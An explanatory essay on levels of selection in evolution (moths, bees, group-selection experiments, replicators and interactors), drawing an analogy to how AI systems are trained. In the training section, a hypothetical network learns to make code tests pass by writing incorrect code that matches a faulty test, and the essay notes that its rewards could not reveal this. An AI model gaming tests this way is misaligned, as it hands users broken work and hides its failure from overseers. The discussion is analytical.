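# The gene's-eye view of evolution and the question of which level maximizes, in organisms and in trained AI systems

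## Natural selection, training, and the question of what is being maximized

The gene's-eye view of evolution explains the traits of living things by the advantage those traits give to genes. Rival approaches explain the same traits by the advantage to the whole organism or to its group. Natural selection produces traits that look designed, such as eyes for seeing and wings for flying, and biologists disagree about whether these traits ultimately serve genes, organisms or groups.

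The gene's-eye view grew out of R. A. Fisher's population genetics, which described evolution as change in gene frequencies, and W. D. Hamilton's work in the 1960s on why animals help their relatives. George Williams introduced the view in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966), and Richard Dawkins elaborated and popularized it in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) (Ågren, 2023, *Genes and organisms in the legacy of the modern synthesis*).

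A similar question arises for AI systems. Developers train an AI system by repeatedly adjusting it to improve some number, and the trained system behaves in ways that look purposeful. It is not obvious which part of the system, if any, has the purpose of improving that number.

### Genes, alleles and fitness

Molecular biologists usually define a gene as a stretch of DNA that encodes a product with a specific function. Ågren explains that Williams and Dawkins used the word more loosely, for any piece of chromosome that lasts through enough generations of sexual reshuffling for selection to act on it. Alleles are alternative versions of a gene that can occupy the same place on a chromosome. Most animals carry their chromosomes in pairs, so they have two alleles at a given place, alike or different. An animal's genotype is its set of alleles, and its phenotype is the form, physiology and behaviour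 that those alleles and the environment together produce.

Fitness is an expected number of offspring or copies, so a well-camouflaged moth that dies by chance in a thunderstorm still had high fitness. Alleles, organisms and groups can all leave copies or descendants, and what raises the expected number for one can lower it for another, so it matters whose fitness is meant.

The peppered moth provides an example of an allele spreading. The moth has a pale, speckled form and a black form, and one copy of a dominant allele is enough to make it black. Van't Hof, Campagne and colleagues (2016), in *The industrial melanism mutation in British peppered moths is a transposable element*, traced this allele to an insertion of 21,925 letters of DNA in a gene called *cortex*. Their best estimate for the date of the mutation is 1819, though their method allows for a much earlier date. At the time, factory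 soot was darkening the bark where the moths rest by day, and birds picked off the pale ones. The first report of a black moth came from Manchester in 1848. At its height, the black form made up about 99% of moths in the industrial heartland, but it has fallen below 5% since 1970 as the air has become cleaner.

Some biologists came to doubt that birds had caused the black moth's decline, so Michael Majerus released 4,864 moths over six years in an unpolluted Cambridgeshire garden and counted the survivors each morning. After his death, Cook, Grant and colleagues analysed his results in *Selective bird predation on the peppered moth* (2012). A black moth's chance of surviving the day was about 91% of a pale moth's (95% interval 84% to 97%), which is enough to account for the decline.

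A small advantage goes a long way. Let *p* be the frequency of a favoured type and *s* its fitness advantage, so that *s* = 0.1 means 10% more offspring than the alternative. The change in one generation, in the standard formula that Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, uses, is

Δ*p* = *s p* (1 − *p*) / (1 + *s p*).

With *s* = 0.1, a type at 1% gains only a tenth of a percentage point in a generation. At 50% it gains 2.4 points, and near 100% it slows down again because almost nothing remains to replace. The whole climb from 1% to 99% takes about 96 generations, or roughly a century for an insect that breeds once a year. (The formula ignores dominance, so for the moth this is only a rough guide.)

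The moth's dark wings were an adaptation, meaning a trait that exists because selection favoured it for one of its effects, in this case concealment. A trait that merely happens to be useful is not an adaptation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005), some biologists reserve the word for improvements in design that build up over many steps and go beyond the variation already present, such as the specialized beaks of Darwin's finches. The moth's dark wings do not meet this stricter definition, because the only change was in how common dark moths were.

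### What selection requires

Nothing in the moth story depends on moths. In what Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the theory, Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions:

1. Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour (variation).
2. The different types survive and reproduce at different rates (differences in fitness).
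3. Parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to future generations (heredity).

The population evolves as long as these conditions hold. They do not specify how traits are inherited, so inheritance could be cultural instead of genetic. They also do not require scarcity. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use and one divides faster, they are under selection.

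They also leave "individual" undefined, and Lewontin looked for candidates at every scale. The smallest were bare molecules. Sol Spiegelman's group had copied RNA in a test tube with an enzyme, and occasional copying errors produced variants. In the presence of a chemical that hinders copying, one variant doubled every 2.0 minutes while the original took 4.1. Without the chemical, both took one minute. Cells also qualify, as in a tumour, which grows because some cells divide faster than their neighbours and crowd them out.

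His best case for selection among groups was the myxoma virus, which Australia introduced to control its rabbits. At first it killed more than 99% of the rabbits it infected, but over the following years it grew milder. Selection among the virus particles inside one rabbit gives no advantage to mildness. However, mosquitoes carry the virus between rabbits and do not bite dead ones, and the virus cannot survive in a carcass. Each rabbit's virus population therefore dies out when the rabbit does, and the milder populations lasted long enough to found new ones.

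Selection can also act at several levels at once, in different directions. Male house mice with one copy of an allele called *t* pass it to about 85% of their effective sperm instead of the usual 50%, which favours *t* over its alternative. Males with two copies are sterile, which selects against *t*. A small mouse population may also depend on one or two dominant males, so it sometimes ends up with only sterile ones and goes extinct, along with its copies of *t*. Lewontin judged the three forces roughly comparable in strength.

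He did not think this was typical. Whole populations usually die out and produce new ones far more slowly than individuals are born and die, so selection among populations should usually be the weaker force. In 1970 he counted only two well-documented cases, the virus and the mouse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, later experiments have given more support to group selection. Either way, the three conditions alone do not identify the gene, or anything else, as the unit of selection.

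### What is the bee's sting for?

A honeybee hive can hold up to 60,000 bees (Ramirez-Moreno, Galizia and Nouvian, 2025, *Division of labour during honeybee colony defence*). Most are workers, females that typically do not reproduce. When a large animal disturbs the hive, guards at the entrance release an alarm scent and other workers fly out to sting. Backward-pointing barbs lodge the sting in the victim's skin, and it tears out of the bee's body as she pulls away, killing her. The detached sting keeps digging in and pumping venom (Strassmann and Queller, 2007, *Insect Societies as Divided Organisms*). Bumblebees don't have this kind of sting (*Envenomation Leads to Venom Protein Reduction and a Recovery Period*), so a bee's sting does not have to kill her. Who, then, benefits from the worker honeybee having one that does?

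One answer is that stinging serves the colony. Darwin gave this answer in *On the Origin of Species* (1859): if stinging is on the whole useful to the community, it meets the requirements of natural selection even though it kills some members (Darwin Online reproduces all versions of the passage). Fisher, later known as a founder of the gene's-eye view, said much the same in a 1912 essay. *Ronald Fisher and group selection* (Asher, 2025) quotes him as attributing the workers' instincts to the selection of hives in which those instincts were well developed. Colonies seem to meet Lewontin's conditions, since they differ in how well they defend themselves, the better defended ones survive to found more colonies, and the new colonies resemble the old.

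Another answer is the good of the bee's genes. A worker shares many of her alleles with the queen and with the queen's offspring that will become queens and drones. When a worker dies from stinging, her copy of the allele for the suicidal sting is lost, but the relatives she protects carry other copies and pass them on to the next generation. This is kin selection, and Strassmann and Queller use it to explain how colonies come to be so cooperative.

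One could even say that the sting is for the bee herself. She was unlikely to have offspring anyway, so she loses little reproduction of her own by dying. Inclusive fitness also credits an individual with its effects on the reproduction of relatives, and by that measure a worker can do better by dying than by holding back. *Appetite for self-destruction*, a paper on stingless bees that bite intruders to the death, states that selection favours self-sacrifice when it raises the worker's inclusive fitness more than a non-suicidal defence would.

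These answers do not obviously disagree about any fact. All of them allow that well-defended hives leave more descendants and that the alleles behind the defence spread as a result. Okasha (2009), in *Units and levels of selection*, makes a related point about the gene's-eye view. He considers it valuable for finding hypotheses, but argues that it cannot by itself settle the level at which selection operates, because selection at any level will appear as a change in gene frequencies. Part of the trouble is that the word "for" is ambiguous. It may refer to the thing that leaves copies of itself (the replicator), the thing that interacts as a whole with its environment (the interactor), the thing that gains in the long run, or the thing that comes to have the design-like traits, and these need not be the same entity.

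### How training works

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. It takes in text or images as numbers and combines them with its parameters through many layers of arithmetic to produce an output. The parameters start out random, so the output is useless at first. Developers choose a training objective, a number that measures how well the network is doing, and change the parameters to improve that number.

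The usual method is gradient descent. Calculus gives, for every parameter at once, the direction in which a small change would make the error larger, and the training program moves each parameter a little way in the opposite direction:

new parameters = old parameters − (step size) × (gradient of the error).

Suppose a network has a single parameter *w* that multiplies its input, and the input 2 should give the output 6. If *w* starts at 1, the output is 2 and the squared error is 16. The gradient is −16, so with a step size of 0.05, *w* moves to 1.8 and the squared error falls to 5.76. Another step takes *w* to 2.28 and the squared error to about 2.1. Further steps bring *w* arbitrarily close to 3. Training a large model repeats this process for billions of parameters and an enormous number of examples.

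Language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, are trained in stages. In pre-training, the network processes a vast amount of text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next word or word-fragment. Its error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the one that came next. Raising that probability from 25% to 50% cuts the error from 1.39 to 0.69. Pre-training produces a network that can continue almost any kind of text.

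Reinforcement learning (RL) works with a reward instead of a correct answer. The network produces something, perhaps a reply or a computer program, and a scoring procedure returns a number. The score may come from human raters, from another network that imitates them, or from an automatic check such as whether the program runs correctly. In the simplest version, the training program changes the parameters in proportion to

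(*R* − *b*) × gradient of log π(*a* | *s*),

where *s* is the situation, *a* is what the network did, π(*a* | *s*) is the probability it gave to doing that, *R* is the reward and *b* is a benchmark such as the average reward. Outputs that score above the benchmark become more likely and those below it less likely. The function π is called the policy: the whole input-to-output behaviour of the network, given as probabilities of actions or texts. The reward enters the formula only as a multiplier on the change to the parameters. Nothing in the method requires the network to receive the reward as an input, or to represent it at all.

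RL is part of post-training, the refinement of a model after its initial training on data. Capability gains increasingly come from this stage, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes particular gains in mathematics, coding and science from systems that work through intermediate steps before giving an answer.

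### Selected for a quantity, or pursuing it

Some researchers describe training as a kind of selection. Arthur counts neural networks as an example of what he calls cumulative selection, a broader category that includes natural selection. *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation* (2025) treats the random starting parameters as a pool of variation, from which gradient descent amplifies the patterns that reduce error. If the comparison holds, the question about the bee also applies to trained networks. Training has improved a score, and the candidates for what pursues that score include the individual parameters, the circuits (parts of the network that carry out an identifiable computation), the whole policy, and the persona (the character, such as a helpful assistant, that a language model simulates in its text).

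A process that improves some quantity can produce an organism or AI system that doesn't pursue that quantity, meaning that it doesn't adjust what it does to keep the quantity high when circumstances change. It is easy to confuse a claim about how the organism or system came to be the way it is with a claim about how it works now.

Arthur adapts a toy model from Dawkins and the philosopher Karen Neander, in which a combination lock has 23 lettered wheels and a target phrase of 23 letters. Guessing whole phrases at random, once a second, would take about 10²⁵ years to hit the target. If each wheel stops turning once it shows the right letter, the search takes about ten minutes. This procedure reliably raises the number of correct letters, but the lock it produces has no goal of spelling anything.

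Wing colour is the same sort of case. Dark wings became common because dark moths survived better, but a moth's wings stay dark even when that no longer helps it survive. When the soot cleared, birds ate the dark moths. Honeybees, however, adjust their behaviour as conditions change. Strassmann and Queller report that a forager returning from a rich patch of flowers dances more intensely, which recruits more foragers. She also dances more if the bees that process nectar unload her quickly, a sign that the hive has room for more. If unloading is slow, she performs a different dance, which draws other workers into processing. It seems fair to say that the colony pursues nectar, since its behaviour shifts to keep a useful supply coming in. Selection favoured this behaviour because nectar helped past colonies reproduce. But no bee keeps count of offspring or copies of alleles, so the colony is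 pursuing nectar and not reproductive success itself.

It is not always clear what quantity natural selection has improved. Lewontin warned against assuming that selection makes a population more productive. A plant-eater that gathers food faster will out-reproduce its neighbours, and its descendants may strip the vegetation and die out. It is easier to say what training improved, because the developers write down the objective, but that objective does not show what the resulting network pursues.

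Suppose developers reward a network whenever a program it writes passes a set of tests. One network might learn good programming habits without having anything much like a goal. Another might work out what the user wanted and revise its code until the code does that. A third might look for whatever will make the tests pass. If the tests are sound, all three can earn the same reward throughout training, so developers could not tell them apart by their rewards. A faulty test might distinguish the second from the third, because the second would write correct code and fail, while the third would write incorrect code to match the test.

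## Adaptation and fortuitous benefit: Williams's case against group selection

In 1962 the zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards argued in *Animal Dispersion in Relation to Social Behaviour* that animals limit their own breeding for the good of their population. A population that eats its food faster than it regrows will starve, and he thought that social behaviour usually prevents this. Red grouse on Scottish moors compete for territories in autumn, and the losers do not breed the following spring. On his account, the contest keeps the number of breeding pairs in line with the food supply, and mass gatherings such as the evening flights of starlings let animals gauge how crowded they are. He held that populations without such restraint had overeaten and died out.

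This account has a problem if some animals ignore the convention. Suppose every bird in a population raises two chicks although it could raise four, and a mutant raises four. If the population later outgrows its food, the restrained birds starve along with the mutant's descendants. Restraint gives them no advantage over their neighbours, so the mutant type keeps spreading. ProSocial World's *Truth and reconciliation for group selection*, a history sympathetic to group selection, names the biologists David Lack and John Maynard Smith among the prominent sceptics. Lack thought that small clutches benefit the parents themselves, since a pair that hatches more chicks than it can feed may end up with fewer survivors. According to Ågren, Williams told his wife that he would rather quit biology than stay in a field that accepted arguments based on the good of the species.

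### A herd of fleet deer, or a fleet herd

Williams began his case in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966) by calling adaptation an onerous concept that biologists should use only where they need it. Flying fish would die if they didn't fall back into the water after each glide, but gravity is enough to explain why they fall. The philosopher Elliott Sober, in *Let's razor Ockham's razor* (1990), agrees that the fall is not an adaptation but thinks simplicity is irrelevant. Selection requires variation, and presumably all fish have always had weight.

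Williams was just as strict about benefits to groups. Earthworms improve the soil as they feed, which benefits many other organisms, but the worm's gut evolved because it nourished worms. The better soil is a fortuitous benefit, a side effect that played no part in the trait's evolution. In his best-known example, if wolves catch the slow deer in a herd, selection makes deer faster, and the whole herd then escapes more easily. Williams distinguished the resulting herd of fleet deer from a fleet herd, which would have features that evolved because they helped some herds outlast others, perhaps a division of labour in which some deer watch for wolves while the rest feed.

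Sober and Wilson, in *Adaptation and Natural Selection revisited* (2011), defend Williams's distinction between adaptation and fortuitous benefit, even though they reject his conclusions about group selection. They derive from it what they call Williams' Principle, that an adaptation at any level requires selection at that level. So even if territories stop grouse from stripping the heather, that does not show that they evolved to do so. A cock with a territory gains food and a mate for himself, and a loser may do better by waiting for a vacancy than by fighting on. In *The Scientific Study of Adaptation*, the last chapter of his book, Williams complained that biologists tend to think of a population as something adapted, when they should think of it as an environment to which its members adapt.

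### Is the simpler explanation more likely to be true?

When wolves attack, musk oxen form a ring, with the adult males facing outwards and the females and young inside, so the males protect animals that are not their relatives. One explanation is that herds that formed rings died out less often and founded more new herds. Williams proposed instead that an animal does best to stand its ground against a predator that is small relative to itself and run from one that is relatively large. Wolves are small enough for a bull to face but large enough to make a cow or a calf flee, so a ring forms as each animal does what is safest for itself.

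Observers could try to tell these explanations apart, for instance by checking whether a bull also stands his ground when he has no herd behind him. Williams preferred the explanation in terms of individuals even without such evidence, because he held that a biologist should attribute an adaptation to no higher a level than the evidence demands.

Sober asks why this preference should lead to the truth, and answers with Bayes' theorem. For two hypotheses H₁ and H₂ and an observation E, the theorem gives

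P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = [P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)] × [P(H₁) / P(H₂)].

The left side is the odds between the hypotheses after the observation. On the right, the first factor compares how strongly the two hypotheses predict the observation, and the second is the odds beforehand. If both predict the musk oxen's ring equally well, the first factor is 1 and the ring is not evidence for either. In that case, if individual selection explains nineteen out of twenty traits of this kind, the odds in its favour remain 19 to 1 after the ring is observed.

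On this reading, Williams's appeal to parsimony is an estimate of how often natural populations meet the conditions for group selection. That makes it a reasonable default, but not a reason to reject group selection in a population observed to meet those conditions. Sober notes that David Sloan Wilson and others have argued that many insect species do meet them. In a later essay, *Philosophy in Science* (2022), Sober adds that the argument depends on what one compares. Individual selection alone is simpler than individual and group selection together, but so is group selection alone.

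### Few groups, slow turnover and mixing

Much therefore depends on whether the conditions for group selection are as rare as Williams believed. Sober illustrates these conditions with groups that grow to 500 members and then split into 50 colonies of ten. Some members are altruists, who lower their own fitness but raise the average fitness of their group. Groups with more altruists reach 500 sooner and are less likely to die out. But within every group, selfish members out-reproduce altruists. If a group takes too long to reach 500, it has no altruists left when it splits. Groups must also stay different from one another, which they won't if members move between them too freely.

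Fisher had made a similar argument about species. In a passage Asher quotes from the 1958 edition of Fisher's main book, Fisher argues that selection among species should matter little because the number of closely related species that ever compete is small compared with the number of individuals within a species, and because a species lasts vastly longer than an individual. This argument is persuasive for whole species but much less so for small groups that form and break up every few generations.

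Williams built this concern with stability into his definition of a gene. He counted any hereditary information as a gene if selection acts on it several or many times faster than it is changed by mutation or by the reshuffling of chromosomes in sexual reproduction. Suppose a piece of chromosome gives its carriers a 5% advantage, and reshuffling breaks it up in 1% of transmissions. Its copies multiply by about 1.05 × 0.99 = 1.04 per generation, so it spreads. A longer piece with the same advantage that breaks up half the time multiplies by only about 1.05 × 0.5 = 0.53, so it disappears despite its advantage. How long a gene can be therefore depends on how strong selection is and how often reshuffling occurs. Ågren points out that the entire genome of the mitochondria (the cell's energy-producing bodies, which have their own DNA) counts as a single gene, because reshuffling does not break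 it up.

A sexual organism's full genotype does not last even one generation, and Williams thought that groups were also too impermanent. Sober objects that this confuses individual things with kinds of things. A particular DNA molecule soon perishes too. What lasts is its type, and types of organism and group can last just as long. The objection works if Williams's point was only that organisms and groups are short-lived. It has less force against his point that sex reshuffles genotypes, because a sexual animal's exact genotype almost never recurs. The comparable question for groups is whether new groups resemble the ones they came from, which has to be settled by observation.

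In the decade after 1966, theorists built mathematical models of when altruism could evolve, and all concluded that it could do so only under a narrow range of conditions. Sober sees these models as filling in the detail of Williams's argument. But the biologist Michael Wade argued in a 1978 review that their assumptions biased them against group selection. In many of them, for example, migrants from all the groups mix before founding new groups, which removes much of the differences between groups that group selection needs.

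Williams accepted one well-documented case of group selection, the *t* allele, which can leave a small mouse population with only sterile males and so drive it extinct. Group selection here removes a harmful allele but builds nothing that resembles an organ of the group. Sober and Wilson likewise stress that group selection does not guarantee a group adaptation. If selection within groups is strong enough, selfishness can spread to every member despite group selection, and it would be absurd to call that outcome a group adaptation.

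### Selecting groups of beetles and hens

Wade also tested group selection directly, in a flour beetle experiment published in 1976. He started each of the 48 populations in a treatment with 16 adults and counted the adults 37 days later. In one treatment he founded the next 48 populations from the largest ones, and in another from the smallest. In a control treatment every population founded exactly one successor, so only selection within populations could have an effect. *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* recounts that after nine rounds, the populations selected for large size averaged 178 beetles and those selected for small size averaged 20. The control populations shrank from over 200 adults to about 50. Selection within populations evidently reduced numbers, and selection among populations largely offset this. Part of the difference came from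 cannibalism, since flour beetles eat one another's eggs and pupae.

William Muir did something similar with laying hens, which often peck their cage-mates to death. Breeders usually choose the hens that lay the most eggs, but in a shared cage a hen may lay more because she bullies the others. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (1996) describes Muir's experiment, begun in 1982, in which he housed the daughters of each cock together and kept or rejected each family as a whole. Between the second and sixth generations, yearly mortality fell from 68% to 8.8%. Mortality was 9.1% in an unselected line whose hens lived alone and so could not peck one another. Yearly egg production per hen originally caged rose from 91 to 237. Most of this gain came from survival. Hens lived an average of 348 days of the year, up from 169, while the daily rate of laying rose from 52% to 68%.

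*Experimental studies of group selection* (2000), a review of work on plants, insects and birds, found group selection in every study, often as strong as individual selection. It also describes laboratory experiments in which selecting individuals for a trait reduced that trait. Selecting plants with a large leaf area produced plants with a smaller one, and selecting beetles that readily emigrated produced lines that emigrated less. The review notes that these traits involve interactions among individuals. A plant may have large leaves partly because it shades its neighbours, and its offspring, grown together in a plot, would then shade one another.

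These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that group selection is too weak to matter. They are weaker evidence about how often it happens in nature, because Wade and Muir created the groups themselves and decided which ones would reproduce. Muir's groups were also families. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Craig and Muir 1996), a companion study of the birds' behaviour, describes the hens as selected on the performance of their kin in groups, and Williams had always accepted that selection among alleles could produce cooperation within families. A peaceable flock would also not necessarily be a group adaptation in his sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists him among the biologists who use the stricter definition of adaptation. The peppered moth's dark wings do not meet that definition because selection only made an existing type more common, and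 a few generations of breeding may have done the same for peaceable hens.

### The sex-ratio test

Williams also proposed a way to test group selection against individual selection in nature, which Sober considers very good reasoning. If selection acts on groups, the sex ratio should suit the group's needs. When food is plentiful, there should be many females and just enough males to fertilize them, since this lets the population grow fastest. When food is scarce, there should be more males, which slows growth and protects the food supply.

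If selection acts on individuals, the sex ratio should be even, for a reason Fisher had given. Every offspring has one mother and one father. Suppose 20 males and 80 females produce 400 young. The average male has 20 offspring and the average female has five, so a son gives his parents more grandchildren than a daughter does. The advantage disappears only when the sexes are equally common. Williams believed that sex ratios were always even, and he took this as decisive evidence for individual selection.

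He did not know that females outnumber males in many species. A year later, in "Extraordinary Sex Ratios" (1967), Hamilton described a number of such cases among insects and mites, and explained them. In some parasitic wasps, one or a few mothers lay their eggs in the same host, the offspring mate with one another there, and only the mated daughters fly off. A mother's sons compete with each other for the same few females, so extra sons add little. If *n* mothers share each host, the stable proportion of sons in Hamilton's model is

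(*n* − 1) / 2*n*.

With two mothers, the predicted proportion of sons is a quarter. With ten it is 45%, and with very many it approaches the half expected from Fisher's argument. With a single mother the formula gives zero, which in practice means just enough sons to fertilize their sisters.

To see how selection produces this bias, suppose two mothers share each host and lay 20 eggs each. "Even" mothers produce 10 sons and 10 daughters, while "biased" mothers produce 5 sons and 15 daughters. In the table, a mother's success is the number of daughters she produces plus the number of daughters her sons fertilize.

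| Mothers on the host | Daughters that leave | Success of an even mother | Success of a biased mother |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two even | 20 | 20 | – |
| One of each | 25 | 26.7 | 23.3 |
| Two biased | 30 | – | 30 |

On a shared host, the even mother does better than the biased one. But hosts with more biased mothers send out more daughters, which outweighs this disadvantage. If the two types are equally common and pair at random, biased mothers average 26.7 and even mothers 23.3, so the bias spreads. Sober and Wilson call the result a compromise between the best outcome for the group, which would have as few sons as possible, and the even ratio that selection within groups favours. They leave open whether such a compromise counts as an adaptation of the group, the individual, both or neither.

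The bias in Hamilton's model depends on how many mothers share a host, not on how much food there is, so his finding does not confirm the prediction that Williams had drawn from group selection. But Williams had relied on even sex ratios as evidence against group selection, and Hamilton's finding shows that they are not always even. In *Natural Selection: Domains, Levels and Challenges* (1992), Williams conceded that selection within a female-biased group favours males, and that only selection among groups can favour the female bias. He also accepted selection among clades, whole branches of the evolutionary tree, some of which survive and divide more often than others.

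## Replicators, vehicles and interactors

Williams singled out genes because they last. Dawkins built a general theory on this idea in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) and *The Extended Phenotype* (1982). His central term is the replicator, which he defined as "anything in the universe of which copies are made" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction*, 2001). Genes are the main example, but Dawkins wanted the term to cover ideas and habits that spread by imitation too, which he named memes.

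A successful replicator lasts a long time in the form of copies (longevity), leaves many copies (fecundity), and is copied accurately (copying fidelity).

Dawkins also drew two distinctions between kinds of replicator, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Units and Levels of Selection* sets out. An active replicator has some influence on its own chance of spreading, while a passive one has none, such as a stretch of DNA that the cell never reads and that has no effect on the body. Separately, a germ-line replicator could be the ancestor of an endless line of copies, while a dead-end replicator could not. The DNA in a chicken's egg is germ-line, but the DNA in a chicken's wing is dead-end, because that line of copies stops when the chicken dies.

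Selection can still act on dead-end replicators. During an infection, the genes of certain immune cells mutate very quickly, and the cells that best recognize the pathogen multiply. The body gets better at fighting the infection, but these improvements are lost when the body dies. Dawkins therefore expected lasting adaptations to favour replicators that are both active and germ-line.

A vehicle is a fairly distinct entity that houses replicators. The usual example is an organism's body. Dawkins thought one could regard a vehicle as a machine programmed to preserve and spread its replicators. Vehicles are short-lived, and Dickins (2023) explains in *The Role of Information in Evolutionary Biology* that they reproduce without replicating, because their offspring are not identical to them.

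### The argument from persistence

Dawkins's case for putting replicators first can be laid out in four steps:

1. Selection takes many generations to build an adaptation, so whatever the adaptation is for must last for many generations.
2. Organisms die, and sexual reproduction breaks up their genotypes.
3. Genes last, in the form of copies.
4. Adaptations are therefore for the good of genes.

In *Replicators and Vehicles* (1982), Dawkins wrote that wings are for flying and spider webs are for catching insects, but DNA is not for anything. He held that all adaptations are for the preservation of DNA, and "DNA itself just is". Maynard Smith, who reviewed *The Extended Phenotype*, describes Dawkins's view that the eye evolved for the benefit of the replicators responsible for its development. On this view, it is foolish to argue about whether a behaviour evolved for the individual or for the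 group, since both are only vehicles.

Step 3 is true of types of gene, not of particular molecules, as Sober pointed out in reply to Williams. The two strands of a DNA molecule separate each time a cell copies it, so after ten rounds only 2 of the 1,024 resulting molecules contain any of the original material. But thumbs have also recurred as a type for millions of years, and they aren't replicators, so recurring as a type isn't enough to make something a replicator.

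Godfrey-Smith (2000), in *The Replicator in Retrospect*, defines Y as a replicate of X if the two are similar in the relevant respects and X helped to produce Y in a way that is responsible for the similarity. A woman who loses a thumb still has children with two thumbs, so their thumbs are not replicates of hers. But if an allele mutates in one of her eggs, the child who grows from that egg inherits the mutation, so the child's allele is a replicate of the one in the egg. This difference lets Dawkins say that genes last in a way that most parts of the body do not.

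Dawkins accepted, as Williams had, that how much DNA counts as one gene is a matter of degree. If there were sex but chromosomes never exchanged pieces, he wrote, each whole chromosome would be a replicator and adaptations would be for the good of the chromosome. The vague boundary is not a serious problem in itself, but Dawkins's view has an odd consequence if two species of bird have identical wings and only one species exchanges pieces of chromosome. The wings would be for the good of short stretches of DNA in that species and of whole chromosomes in the other, although they do the same thing for every bird.

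Step 2 applies only to sexual species. An asexual organism passes on its whole genome nearly unchanged, and Fisher treated such a genome as a single gene. Dawkins agreed that the genome was a replicator but denied that the organism was, partly because organisms do not pass on changes to their bodies. An asexual stick insect that loses a leg still has six-legged daughters. The philosopher David Hull thought that asexual organisms could be replicators, and Godfrey-Smith sides with him. Either way, persistence does not favour small pieces of DNA over whole genomes in these species. This is a large exception, since for at least half the history of life no organism had the kind of sexual reshuffling that animals and plants have.

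A passive replicator may persist for millions of years without contributing to any adaptation, which is why Dawkins needed the condition that a replicator be active. Some critics think that he then overstated the causal role of genes. Lewontin objected that genes cannot make themselves any more than they can make a protein, because a complex machinery of proteins does the copying. Godfrey-Smith compares a gene to a page on a photocopier, because the page is responsible for what the copy looks like but does not do the copying.

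He also separates explaining how each generation builds a complicated body from explaining how differences pass from parents to offspring. The first requires the whole life cycle, including the cell's machinery and the environment. For the second, replicators are the right thing to study. The peppered moth's *cortex* allele accounts for why some moths have black wings and tend to have black-winged offspring, though it does not contain instructions for building a wing.

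The most doubtful part of the argument is step 1. An eye takes many generations to evolve, and something must carry the improvements from one generation to the next, but it does not follow that the eye is for the benefit of whatever carries them. Each of a long series of animals saw a little better than its rivals and left more offspring as a result. Godfrey-Smith says that eyes are for enabling organisms to see, because it is whole organisms that deal with the world better for having them. That can be true however short the organisms' lives are. Dawkins has shown that genes are what lasts in sexual species, but he needs a further assumption to conclude that adaptations are for their benefit.

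### Beaver dams and climbing caterpillars

Dawkins argued that a phenotype can extend beyond the organism's body, where biologists usually take it to end. A beaver's dam creates a pond, which protects the beaver's home from predators and lets the beaver swim to food. Suppose one allele leads beavers to build better dams than its alternative does. If the resulting ponds help its carriers leave more offspring, the allele spreads because of its effect on the pond, just as another might spread because of its effect on teeth. The dam and the pond are then part of the allele's extended phenotype.

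An organism's effect on its surroundings is an extended phenotype only if it helps some of the organism's alleles spread at the expense of their alternatives. Earthworms improve the soil, for example, but this would count only if the better soil had that effect on the worms' alleles. Williams's distinction between an adaptation and a fortuitous benefit therefore applies outside the body too.

A parasite gene's extended phenotype can include the behaviour of its host. Spongy moth caterpillars usually climb trees to feed at night and hide lower down during the day. When a certain virus infects them, they stay near the top and die there, and their bodies liquefy and drip virus onto the leaves below. In 2011 Kelli Hoover and colleagues traced this behaviour to a single viral gene, which codes for an enzyme that inactivates one of the caterpillar's moulting hormones. Caterpillars infected with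 a virus lacking the gene died lower down, and putting the gene back restored the effect.

The caterpillar climbs using its own muscles and nerves, but the climbing benefits the virus's genes and not the caterpillar. Dawkins took such cases as a reason to pay less attention to bodies, and he later wrote that he had coined the term "vehicle" "not to praise it but to bury it". On his view, biologists should ask which replicators have which effects, and it makes little difference whether those effects are bundled into organisms.

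The philosopher Kim Sterelny and two colleagues extended the replicator instead of the phenotype. They argued that if generations of animals reuse the same burrow, the burrow can be a replicator, since its features pass from one generation to the next without going through DNA. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that any case described in terms of extended replicators can be redescribed in terms of extended phenotypes, and vice versa, so we can speak of either selfish burrows or selfish genes for burrowing. But it is still a factual question whether a change to a particular burrow, such as an extra entrance, would reappear in later generations if the animals' genes stayed the same.

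### Hull's correction

In 1980 Hull argued that biologists were using the phrase "unit of selection" for two different roles. His later wording, which Godfrey-Smith quotes, defines a replicator as an entity that "passes on its structure largely intact in successive replications". An interactor is an entity that interacts with its environment as a cohesive whole, in a way that causes some replicators to leave more copies than others. When a bird eats a pale moth on a dark tree, the moth is the interactor and its alleles are the replicators.

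Interactors resemble Dawkins's vehicles, but Hull avoided that word because, according to Bergandi in *Natural Selection Among Replicators, Interactors and Transactors*, he worried that it made organisms sound like passive tools of all-powerful replicators. The word also suggests that a replicator must ride inside something else. The *t* allele in mice gets into more than half of a male's effective sperm through its own effects on how sperm develop and function. Biologists can describe such an allele as both a replicator and an interactor. Hull's definition allows interactors at any level, including alleles and groups.

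It can be hard to tell which entity is the interactor. Biologists can use a statistical method called contextual analysis to test whether a group's properties help predict its members' fitness after accounting for the members' own traits. For example, if equally peaceful hens live longer in peaceful cages than in violent ones, the cage's peacefulness helps predict how long a hen lives, beyond her own temperament. The biologists who introduced the method warned that it cannot establish causes by itself. Sober and Wilson also complained that Hull's definition of an interactor was too imprecise to decide between rival candidates.

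### Four questions about a honeybee colony

The philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd added two more roles to Hull's. Her entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes four questions that people have in mind when they ask about the unit of selection:

- Which entity passes on its structure through copying? (the replicator)
- Which entity meets the environment as a whole, and so makes copying uneven? (the interactor)
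- Which entity gains in the long run? (the beneficiary)
- Which entity comes to have the design-like traits? (the bearer of adaptations, or in Lloyd's phrase the manifestor of adaptation)

Hull accepted the additions. They help in working out what the honeybee's sting is for, because the four questions have different answers for a honeybee colony.

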